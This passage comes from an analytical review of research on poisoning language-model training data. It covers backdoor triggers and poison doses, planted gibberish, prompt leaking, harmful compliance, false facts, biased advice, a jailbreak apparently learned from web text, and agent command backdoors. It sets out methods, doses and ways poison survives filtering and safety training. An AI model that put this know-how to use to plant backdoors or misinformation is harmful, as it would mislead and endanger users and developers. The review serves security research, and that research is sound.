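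*Homeopathic Learning* reports a fine-tuning result that points the same way. Removing the names from all examples, poisoned and clean, eliminated the German replies in all nine settings tested, including some where the rate had been above 90%. Without the name, nothing distinguished the prompts that should lead to German from those that shouldn't. But some of the nine settings had no clean data, so contradiction by clean examples can't be the whole explanation.

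The same reasoning applies to backdoors with common triggers. An attacker might want a coding agent to sabotage any American software project it works on, but ordinary corpora are full of American software projects without sabotage. A backdoor with such a broad trigger is therefore less protected from the influence of clean text than one triggered by a rare, exact string. How much less depends on whether the clean text shows the model working without sabotage in that situation or only mentions the situation.

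### How conspicuous a trigger has to be

A rare trigger stands out from clean data, but a trigger can also stand out by changing the input a lot. Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied this second case in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, using points in space rather than text as inputs. Clean points form two clouds around opposite centers, and a classifier has to tell which cloud a point came from. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the points in one cloud (the poison fraction), moves each of them a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction (the trigger strength), and gives them the other cloud's label. For each poison fraction, the budget curve gives the smallest trigger strength that reaches a chosen attack success rate.

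The classifier is a single artificial neuron with the output

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + b.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the inputs. The second measures how far the point lies along a direction $u$ and squares the result, and $b$ is a constant. Seddik and Seddik compare a version without feature learning, in which $\beta$ is zero, with one in which $u$ has adapted to detect the trigger.

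Without feature learning, the poison tilts the weights $w$ in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies a distance $\alpha$ along the trigger's direction, so the trigger changes the output by about $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this change constant as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker must increase the trigger strength $\alpha$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$. With feature learning, the poison makes $\beta$ grow in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. Squaring the triggered input's position contributes another $\alpha^2$, so the output changes by about $\pi\alpha^4$, and $\alpha$ only has to grow in proportion to $\pi^{-1/4}$. If the poison becomes 10,000 times rarer, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger without feature learning, but only 10 times stronger with it. A small poison fraction doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs in either case.

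Simulations on artificial data and on data modeled on three image datasets gave slopes close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$ for poison fractions between 1% and 36%. A full neural network trained on the same kinds of data also needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features. The formulas imply that a trigger can be weakest in a direction where clean data vary little, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. The paper's commentary states the reverse, but the required strength is inversely proportional to a quantity that shrinks as clean data vary more in that direction.

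Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the fixed-count result, but it supports a weaker claim. They assume an unlimited supply of training data, so their formulas contain the fraction of poisoned examples but not the number. If an attacker keeps the number fixed while the corpus grows 22-fold, roughly the range in the gibberish experiments, the fraction falls 22-fold and the trigger has to become about 2.2 times stronger to compensate. Without feature learning, it would have to become 4.7 times stronger. In their neuron model, an attack with the same trigger and number of poisoned examples therefore weakens slowly as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues, however, used the same trigger in every corpus, and their attack was no weaker in the largest one.

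The two results could still be compatible if an unusual string is already a much stronger trigger than a language model needs, but trigger strength has no clear equivalent in text. The poison fractions in the simulations were thousands of times higher than the lowest rate in the gibberish experiments. Seddik and Seddik also set the direction $u$ to its best possible value instead of training it. When they did train it, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment with the trigger. They leave networks with hidden layers and limited training data to future work. Their model gives a plausible reason why feature learning makes backdoors easier to install, but it can't be used to predict how many poisoned documents a language model needs.

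### Triggers that require several strings

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) counted examples directly, using post-trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The payload was always the same short phrase. The trigger required $k$ particular strings to appear together in the input, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Inputs with only some of the strings served as counterexamples, because a model that responded to any single string would not have learned the intended rule.

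Kaneko fine-tuned models on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the average of the missed-trigger and false-alarm rates on new inputs down to 5%. This number grew with $k$. That number includes the counterexamples, so an attacker who wants a selective backdoor may have to plant those too. The measurement is coarse because each tested number is roughly three times the previous one.

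Kaneko mainly asked whether a defender could reconstruct the trigger rule. The defender fine-tuned a model to detect whether an input met the condition. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, and the two counts never differed by more than one step. A more realistic defender doesn't have correct labels, so Kaneko used an existing method, Piccolo, to search a backdoored model for likely trigger strings, then labeled inputs by whether they set off the backdoor. With these labels, some of the defender's attempts to reconstruct the rule still missed the 5% target after 10,000 examples when the trigger had nine strings, and most missed it when the trigger had ten.

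In theory, attacker and defender are closely matched because training on labeled examples installs a trigger rule only if the model learns it, so an attacker can't plant a rule that the model is unable to learn. A second experiment, using lists of 16 numbers, shows how much this limit can matter. In the easy version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. On new lists, where guessing would give 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at responding only to triggered lists rose from 51% with 10 triggered training examples to 58% with 100, 79% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. In the hard version, the trigger depended on the remainder after dividing a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers by 1,024. All four models stayed at about 50% on new lists, even with 10,000 triggered examples, because they had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

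For the same payload, the number of examples needed can therefore range from modest to out of reach. Kaneko did not vary the amount of clean data independently, so the experiments don't test whether the number needed stays constant as clean data grows. They also don't measure how the number grows with a more complicated payload, since the model only had to produce one fixed phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with a more elaborate payload, a hidden tool call. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data.

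## Four planted behaviors compared after chatbot training

Most people use finished chatbots, so a planted behavior that disappears in post-training is of little use to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison placed only in the pretraining text still affects a model after post-training. They tested four behaviors with the same setup: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, preferring a chosen product or false fact, and complying with harmful requests. The poison had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots for every behavior except compliance. The researchers explained this exception differently in the published paper than in its first version.

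### One pipeline for four behaviors

The team used code from OLMo, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models, to pretrain models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. It trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. Each poisoned model received one kind of poison, which made up 0.1% of its training tokens and appeared at random points in the corpus.

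All of the poisoned documents were demonstrations. Developers mark who is speaking in a conversation with a fixed set of symbols, called a chat template. An outsider can't know which template a future model will use, so the researchers wrote the poison in the templates of five other models and used a different one in post-training.

Post-training had two steps, both on clean data. The first was supervised fine-tuning on a public collection of helpful conversations and on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of paired replies. Some of the preferred responses are unsafe, so the researchers filtered them with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The second step was preference training on the same two datasets. The researchers did not use the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to train agents.

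The researchers put the poison directly into the corpus, so their results don't depend on how much of it would survive a developer's data cleaning. They expect the prompt-repeating and false-preference documents to pass most filters because they are ordinary English. Filters for toxic or improbable text might catch the other two kinds. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested a different cleaning step, in which a language model rewrites web pages before training. Rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

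Poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus may also be harder now than it was in 2024. Zhang and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a dataset maker copies it. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's text, so those edits could poison about 0.27% of the corpus. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents. Altering the same fraction of Wikipedia would poison about 0.004% of documents, so an attacker would need other sources to reach 0.1%.

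### Gibberish at lower and lower rates

To test for gibberish, the researchers added the trigger to instructions the models had not trained on and counted replies with a perplexity above 100, as measured by Llama 3 8B Instruct. Even after both post-training steps, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, their replies were as fluent as those of clean models, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the behavior.

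Because this attack worked best, the researchers used it to search for the lowest effective rate. They pretrained all five model sizes again with 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens poisoned. At 0.01% the attack worked about as well as at 0.1%. The lowest rate at which it clearly survived post-training was 0.001%, or 1 million poisoned tokens. Those tokens probably made up a few thousand documents, since each document was a short exchange ending in 256 random characters.

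These figures agree fairly well with the later fixed-count result. Zhang and colleagues put the minimum between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues found a range of 100 to 250 documents, or 168,000 to 420,000 tokens. The agreement is only approximate because the two teams used different thresholds and tested at different stages.

The search doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned tokens matters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always 1 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues reported a minimum rate, but their results would look the same if the attack needed a fixed number of documents. They searched for a minimum only for gibberish, so the minimum for the other three behaviors could be higher or lower.

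The fixed corpus also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The smallest model trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest on about 14, somewhat below the usual 20. Apparent differences in vulnerability between larger and smaller models may therefore not be due to size alone.

### Repeating the prompt

Companies often give a chatbot confidential instructions that users can't see, and a competitor might want to read them. To train the model to leak these instructions, the poisoned text contains chats in which a user asks a harmless question followed by the trigger, and the assistant repeats the question word for word. The researchers measured leakage as the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the prompt and the reply, divided by the length of the prompt. They sampled ten replies per prompt and kept the highest score, because a real attacker could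 try repeatedly.

A clean model leaks some of its prompt if a user asks for it cleverly enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the backdoor with a handcrafted extraction request given to clean models. The backdoor leaked less than this request in the 604-million-parameter model and more in larger ones, and its advantage grew with repeated attempts. Of the four behaviors, only prompt repetition showed a clear effect of model size. The researchers suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

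The test was easier than stealing a developer's instructions. The models repeated ordinary tasks from the user's own message, whereas a developer's instructions usually sit in a separate part of the input, and developers may train a chatbot not to reveal them. The experiment shows that a trigger can make a chatbot copy text, but not that the trigger would override training to keep that text secret.

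### Preferring a product or a false fact

The preference attack had no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and wrote poison in which an assistant always favored one side. They picked the favored product at random but always chose the wrong side of a factual comparison, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. Each pair had 50 questions, 40 for the poison and 10 for testing.

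For each test question, the researchers compared the probabilities of two prepared replies and counted the model as favoring the attacker's choice if it gave that reply a higher probability than the alternative. Poisoned models favored the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, at every model size and after both post-training steps. The increases were all below 25 percentage points. In a sample conversation, the finished 7-billion-parameter chatbot said California was larger than Texas and gave false areas for both.

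The researchers define persistence loosely enough that both this modest shift and nearly universal gibberish count. The dose was also unusual because only about 4,000 different conversations filled 100 million tokens, so each short exchange must have appeared hundreds of times. A developer who removes duplicate text might remove much of this kind of poison.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* includes a near-replication with smaller models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers reused three of the brand pairs, including Boeing and Airbus, and poisoned a separate set of models for each. They scored how often a model gave a higher probability to the attacker's brand than to its rival in otherwise identical replies. At every size, models pretrained with 0.1% poison scored 19 to 21 points higher than clean models. The researchers then fine-tuned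 all the models on clean chat and safety data.

Fine-tuning weakened the bias considerably, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, or 7.4 points. The 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9 points and the largest kept 2.6. The test used only 20 questions per brand pair, so differences this small may be noise.

This replication also gives some evidence on number versus share, because the researchers increased the corpus in step with model size, at about 40 tokens per parameter. The 709-million-parameter model therefore trained on about eleven times as much text as the smallest. At a tenth of the poisoning rate, it received about the same number of poisoned tokens:

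| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Bias after pretraining | Bias after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

After pretraining, the bias in these models tracked the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than their share of the corpus. This is surprising for an untriggered behavior, since a larger corpus should contain more text that contradicts the planted preference. Direct comparisons of two brands may be so rare in clean text that the questions work almost like a trigger. The larger models may also have learned more from each example, which would hide any effect of dilution. Because each brand pair had only 40 different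 poisoned examples, a larger dose mostly meant more repetitions of the same text.

Even in these favorable conditions, the poisoning took many documents. The paper's poisoning comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 260,000 tokens would fill several thousand of them. They shifted the smallest model's preference by 9.5 points, and fine-tuning removed about half of that shift.

The researchers also removed the conversational labels from the poison to make it harder to filter. This made little difference after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the largest model showed no bias from the unlabeled version, compared with 2 to 3 points from the labeled versions. Poison that looks less like a conversation may get past filters more easily but influence the finished chatbot less.

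### Complying with harmful requests

For the compliance attack, Zhang and colleagues took harmful questions from HH-RLHF, added the trigger, and followed each with a harmful answer. They tested the finished chatbots on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 2 to count unsafe replies. With the trigger present, poisoned models gave no more unsafe replies than clean ones.

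When the trigger followed a harmful request, however, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model often produced incoherent text rather than simply refusing. In one example, it began to introduce the hateful speech the user had requested, then repeated a string of meaningless phrases. In another, it wrote garbled sentences about forged medical orders, while a clean model given the same prompt and trigger wrote a readable, safe reply.

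A safety classifier can't distinguish a model that has learned to refuse from one that tries to comply and fails, because neither gives useful harmful information. So the low rate of unsafe replies doesn't explain why the attack failed.

### Did safety training remove the backdoor?

A natural explanation is that safety training directly counters compliance with harmful requests but doesn't target the other behaviors. The setup seems to fit, because the harmful questions in the poison came from the same dataset the researchers later used to teach safe replies. No part of post-training specifically discouraged gibberish or a preference for one brand. Zhang and colleagues gave this kind of explanation in their October 2024 preprint, writing that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor".

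For that to be true, the model must have learned to comply before safety training began. But in the version of the paper published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, Zhang and colleagues write that the poisoned model could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even after pretraining alone. Both versions include the same example from that stage, in which the largest model drifts into nonsense when asked about smuggling drugs. The evidence is limited because the researchers give examples for this stage rather than a success rate.

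The breakdowns after post-training also support the later explanation. If safety training had erased the trigger's effect, the poisoned chatbot should have answered like the clean one. The trigger still changed its behavior, but not in a way an attacker could use.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that compliance takes more examples to learn than the other behaviors. A model can produce gibberish without writing a sensible sentence, and it can repeat a prompt by copying its input. To shift a preference, the poison only has to make one of two short replies more probable. But to comply, a model has to write a relevant answer to a request it has never seen. After pretraining, the largest model could recommend a printer in fluent prose, but it had seen that comparison many times in the poison.

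The short training runs may also have contributed. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues think a more capable model might learn to comply if given enough poison. Halder and colleagues found that the relation between the poisoning rate and the damage to a model's general performance changes during training. They did not test harmful compliance, but their result suggests that findings from the first 5% of a run may not hold later.

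Models already trained to chat easily learn to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. Souly and colleagues planted this behavior in chat models with small numbers of fine-tuning examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with a fine-tuning dataset that included 4,500 refusal examples. Poisoning 90 of these (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, while compliance without it stayed near zero.

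The same paper shows that safety training can remove compliance once a model has learned it. In models of three sizes with a 0.5% poisoning level, clean preference training on HH-RLHF deactivated the backdoor. A program that scores the quality of replies then gave similar scores with and without the trigger. In the earlier Sleeper Agents experiments, by contrast, backdoors planted by fine-tuning mostly survived safety training. It is therefore plausible that safety training removes some backdoors, but that probably isn't why the compliance attack failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

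Post-training can also weaken behaviors it doesn't target, so the other half of the explanation is too simple as well. In the brand replication, fine-tuning on general chat and safety data removed most of the bias in larger models. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they used demonstration documents to plant a harmful agent command. After clean post-training, their largest model produced the command on at most 3.2% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Declaration documents were much more effective at planting the command.

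Hu and colleagues' distinction between patterns of response and beliefs can't fully explain the results, because producing gibberish after a trigger is also a pattern of response, and it survived chatbot training almost intact. The difficulty of the payload probably matters too, since the agent had to produce a command with one exact web address. Small changes to the weights could break that command without making a gibberish reply any more sensible.

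The measure also affects which behaviors seem to survive. Zhang and colleagues counted a planted preference as successful if one prepared reply became more probable than another, even if the chatbot would rarely have written either. They counted the compliance attack as successful only if the chatbot wrote an unsafe answer itself. Comparing the probabilities of a prepared harmful answer and a prepared refusal might have revealed a lasting effect there too. The finding that three attacks persisted and one did not is therefore weak evidence for ranking the behaviors by durability.

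### Jailbreak text in a released model

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives a first-hand account of one well-known claim that text from the web made a released model, DeepSeek R1, comply with harmful requests. Pliny had published a code repository of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a short prompt that mentioned Pliny by name got R1 to drop its usual restrictions, even though the model had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned from the repository during training.

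If Figueroa and Pliny are right, the case fits the idea that compliance is easier to plant in a capable model. R1 could already write coherent answers, so the repository only had to teach it what Pliny's name implied. But they inferred the cause from R1's behavior without examining its training data, and they report no control, such as the same prompt with an invented name. The prompt may have worked because it asked the model to play an unrestricted character, or R1 may have learned about Pliny from other pages.

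The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports a similar case involving Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny said that this jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch instructions that Pliny had placed on the web months earlier. Because the tool supplied those instructions during the conversation, they could affect the model's reply even if they had never been in its training data, so the case is not evidence of training-data poisoning.

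## False facts and biased advice

An attacker can plant three kinds of false facts and biased advice without a trigger. A changed fact makes the model answer a factual question incorrectly, such as which of two mountains is taller. A changed preference makes it favor one product or person where the choice is a matter of judgment. Situational advice favors the attacker's interest only when the user's circumstances make that worthwhile. For example, a chatbot might give sound pension advice to almost everyone but steer people who have just inherited money toward one company's fund.

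Zhang and colleagues used pretraining text to change both the facts a model states and the preferences it expresses, though the shifts were modest. The closest evidence for advice that is biased only in certain situations comes from fine-tuning. A dishonest insider might well want this kind of bias most, because an evaluator who asks the chatbot to rank pension funds would see nothing wrong.

### Medical misinformation in a pretraining corpus

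Alber and colleagues at New York University planted false medical claims in The Pile, a public training corpus, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which come up more than 14 million times in The Pile, according to the technology site TechSpot. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false articles written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more harmful content on the targeted topics, and also on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

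The team then looked for the smallest harmful dose. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, as Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The misinformation came from 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost $5 to generate. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the test used adversarial prompts, so the increase may be smaller for ordinary questions.

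*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measures harm through a blinded clinical review of passages the models had written. Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding test, comparing the probabilities of two prepared replies.

TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and that neither instruction tuning nor better prompts removed the effect of the poisoning. Checking the models' output against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team's senior researcher works. About a fifth of the passages flagged by this check were false alarms.

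The poisoned documents were a tiny share of the corpus, but there were eight times as many as the 250 that make a model output gibberish, and their effect was far weaker.

### Overturning facts a model already knows

Developers often update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which gives an attacker another chance to poison it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how much repetition it takes to overturn a fact the model has already learned. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 facts, such as the capital of France. Each passage gave either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one, in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

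For a question $x$ with correct answer $y^+$ and false answer $y^-$, they measured the model's preference as

$$\Delta LL = \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x).$$

A negative value means that the model favors the falsehood. The researchers also sorted the models' written answers into correct, planted and ambiguous ones.

When 10% of the passages were false, 5% to 9% of answers matched the planted falsehood. When half were false, only 27% to 33% did, probably because the models' earlier training still influenced their answers. The share passed 55% only when at least 90% of the passages were false. The proportion of ambiguous answers changed little, so the models mostly switched from one definite answer to another instead of becoming unsure.

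A preference typically held steady for a while and then flipped abruptly. When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages per step, that is about 4,000 passages, or fewer than 80 per fact. That is a small number, but the models were training on nothing else, whereas a web corpus would mix those 80 passages with billions of others. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of false passages from the effect of their share, because raising the share both added false passages and removed true ones.

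Models gave the planted answers even when questions were worded differently from the training passages. Before poisoning, one model correctly answered in every question format that hockey players hit a puck. Afterward it answered "ball" to direct and true-or-false questions, and it often ignored instructions to use a strict format such as yes or no. Models also supported their false answers with invented facts, such as helium having four protons. Correct answers also declined when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, but there the models gave ambiguous answers more often than the planted ones.

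The training also sharply lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and late in training the models' justifications broke down into repeated fragments. Alber and colleagues saw no such decline on their benchmarks, but their poison was a tiny fraction of a large and varied corpus. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would have to use less one-sided training data than Churina and colleagues did.

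### Documents written as if a falsehood were true

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a more sophisticated way to change what a model treats as true than repeating a false sentence. Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic developed it in 2025 as a tool for safety research. Researchers describe a consistent world in which the false fact is true, including the evidence for it and its consequences. A language model then writes thousands of varied documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The target model trains on these documents, which are closely related to declaration documents, by ordinary next-token prediction.

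To predict such text well, a model has to learn both the fact and what follows from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave it tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way generally applied their planted facts in such tasks. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of a single description.

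Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four groups of decreasing plausibility:

| Group | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
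| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The models kept to most of the claims in the first three groups even when the researchers told them that they had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also did so when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Longer reasoning, tested up to about 1,200 tokens on another model, Qwen3-32B, made little difference either.

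The obvious errors were more fragile. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell planted falsehoods from true statements using a smaller model's internal activity. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

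Churina and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, although one would expect a model to know the common facts best. How widely known a fact is may matter less than how many other facts depend on it. A model can call the tiger the fastest animal without revising much else, but an inverse cube law contradicts a large part of physics.

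Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each fact, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar method with 10,000. Neither figure is a minimum, but these results don't show that a few hundred documents are enough. Slocum and colleagues also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts, partly because the model otherwise tended to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. An outsider who poisons a web corpus wouldn't need to add ordinary text, because the corpus already contains it.

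The order of training also favors the method of Slocum and colleagues, who planted the falsehood in a finished chat model and tested it right afterward. A falsehood planted in pretraining would have to survive all of post-training first. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the effects of declaration documents for agent commands did survive post-training, which gives some reason to think that the effects of documents about false facts might too.

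### When a false answer changes a decision

A model that gives a false answer doesn't always act on it. Tian and Rizoiu continued the training of eight models of 500 million to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each of several countries. In direct comparisons, the models then favored the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. Each model also played a game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fit its answers.

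The game ended with the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for models trained on true statements. Far more of the models' beliefs about capitals seemed to have changed when the models were questioned directly than when they played the game. Slocum and colleagues got different results, perhaps because their documents were varied and spelled out what followed from each falsehood, while the statements here were short and repetitive.

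The false statements also caused errors that the attacker did not intend. Gemma-2-9B picked the true capital on 61.7% of boards, compared with 88.1% for its counterpart trained on true statements, and more than half of that drop came from picking cities other than the planted one. Its answers pointed partly to the true capital and partly to the planted one, and the best match for such a mixture can be a third city.

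Direct questions can miss damage as well as exaggerate it. In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. In a short training run, the researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages with the false story, which made up 1.76% of the total.

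When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings on the fires, the model claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers. It did so in 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so an evaluator who searched for that number would have missed the other 8.

In a further test, the researchers varied the number in the posts and the wording separately. Posts that gave the correct number, 24, but mentioned arrests for arson still led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of responses. An attacker can therefore build a misleading story around accurate figures, which makes it harder to catch with a fact check.

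### Clean text on the same subject

Clean text can contradict a false claim that has no trigger, so a larger corpus should dilute it. Alber and colleagues assumed dilution when they extended their result to Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. They estimated that an attack would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many as in their original result, to keep the share of poisoned tokens at 0.001%. If the number of articles needed to plant medical misinformation did not grow with the corpus, 2,000 would still be enough.

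Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked at false claims that were already on the web. They took 12 disputed medical claims and estimated how many documents in several training corpora supported or opposed each one, using GPT-4o to classify samples. They then questioned models that had trained on those corpora. How often a model repeated a claim tracked the share of documents supporting it more closely than their number. Some of their estimates for Dolma, the 2.3-trillion-token corpus behind an early OLMo model, show how far the two can come apart:

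| Unsupported claim | Documents in support | Share in support, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Fluoridated water raises cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 330 | 66% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% |

The magnet therapy and microchip claims have the same number of supporting documents. All three models with public training data denied the microchip claim when asked whether there was any evidence for it, but none denied that magnet therapy works. Two of the models did explain how the microchips worked when the question assumed they existed.

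The estimates also suggest how many documents an attacker would need. If 46,000 documents are 31% of those that take a side on vaccines and autism, about 102,000 oppose the claim, and an attacker would have to add some 56,000 to match them. For magnet therapy, a few hundred could change the balance substantially. Equal numbers may not be the right target, however, because convincing documents might have more effect than their number implies. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models resolve conflicts partly by how often a claim appears and partly by how trustworthy its source looks.

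The comparison is consistent with dilution but can't establish it, because the dozen claims differ in many ways besides their share of support. For example, the claim that vaccines contain microchips is implausible on its face, and post-training may have taught the models to reject well-known conspiracy theories.

Tian and Rizoiu came closer to testing this question. They took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. Answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. But training on true statements about the same countries suppressed the false answers. Clean text therefore seems to counteract a planted fact mainly when it addresses the same question, though in this experiment all the clean text came after the poison rather than mixed in with it.

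Correcting a model's answer did not always correct the decisions that depended on it. In one version of the experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked it on only 10.8% of boards in the card game, slightly below chance. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

In the brand-preference experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, results for the 65-million- and 709-million-parameter models matched closely, but results for two other models differed more. About 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model's preference by 16.0 points after pretraining, while about 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's by 11.2 points. The difference could be noise, or it could be dilution, since the larger model trained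 on almost nine times as much text.

To test whether the number of false documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows, researchers would have to plant the same documents in corpora of different sizes, let the clean text on the subject grow with the corpus, and keep the model the same. None of these studies did so. Their results do suggest that the number is least likely to stay constant for contested subjects, on which an attacker might most want to sway the public.

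### Slant that depends on the user

A planted preference can spread beyond its subject, which makes it easier to notice. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. The slant was weaker on questions further from the topics of those conversations, but it still affected a separate test of gender bias. An attacker who wants a chatbot to favor one candidate might therefore also change its answers on subjects that don't matter to the attacker.

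To slant advice only in certain situations, an attacker instead needs a bias that most users don't trigger. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, planted a behavior that depends on the user's dialect. They fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 chat models on ordinary instructions, plus a few examples in which a question in African American Vernacular English received a toxic, stereotyped reply. With roughly 40 such examples, 1% of a dataset of about 4,000, the 1-billion-parameter model became markedly more toxic toward users of the dialect. Its replies to the same questions in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the 3-billion-parameter model.

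A dialect is harder to find than a secret phrase because it involves both grammar and vocabulary, so searching for a single string would not reveal it. But the model only had to recognize a style and respond with abuse. To mislead people who have just inherited money, it would have to infer their circumstances from what they say, then give advice that sounds reasonable but serves the attacker.

Biasing advice only for people in a particular financial situation, such as heirs, is likely to take more examples. In Kaneko's fine-tuning experiments, the number needed grew with the number of strings that had to appear together, and people can reveal their financial situation in far more ways than a list of strings could cover. Ordinary advice to heirs in the corpus would also counteract the poison, although honest advice to everyone else could teach the model when not to give biased advice.

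## Harmful commands from an agent

An agent can do harm directly, whereas biased advice from a chatbot does harm only if someone follows it. Coding agents run commands on their users' computers, often without anyone reading each command first, so a single planted command could give an attacker control of the machine. Researchers had already planted such commands by tampering with fine-tuning, as in the *SilentCall* experiments. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the first test of whether poisoned pretraining text alone can make a finished agent take a harmful action.

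### From web text to a working agent

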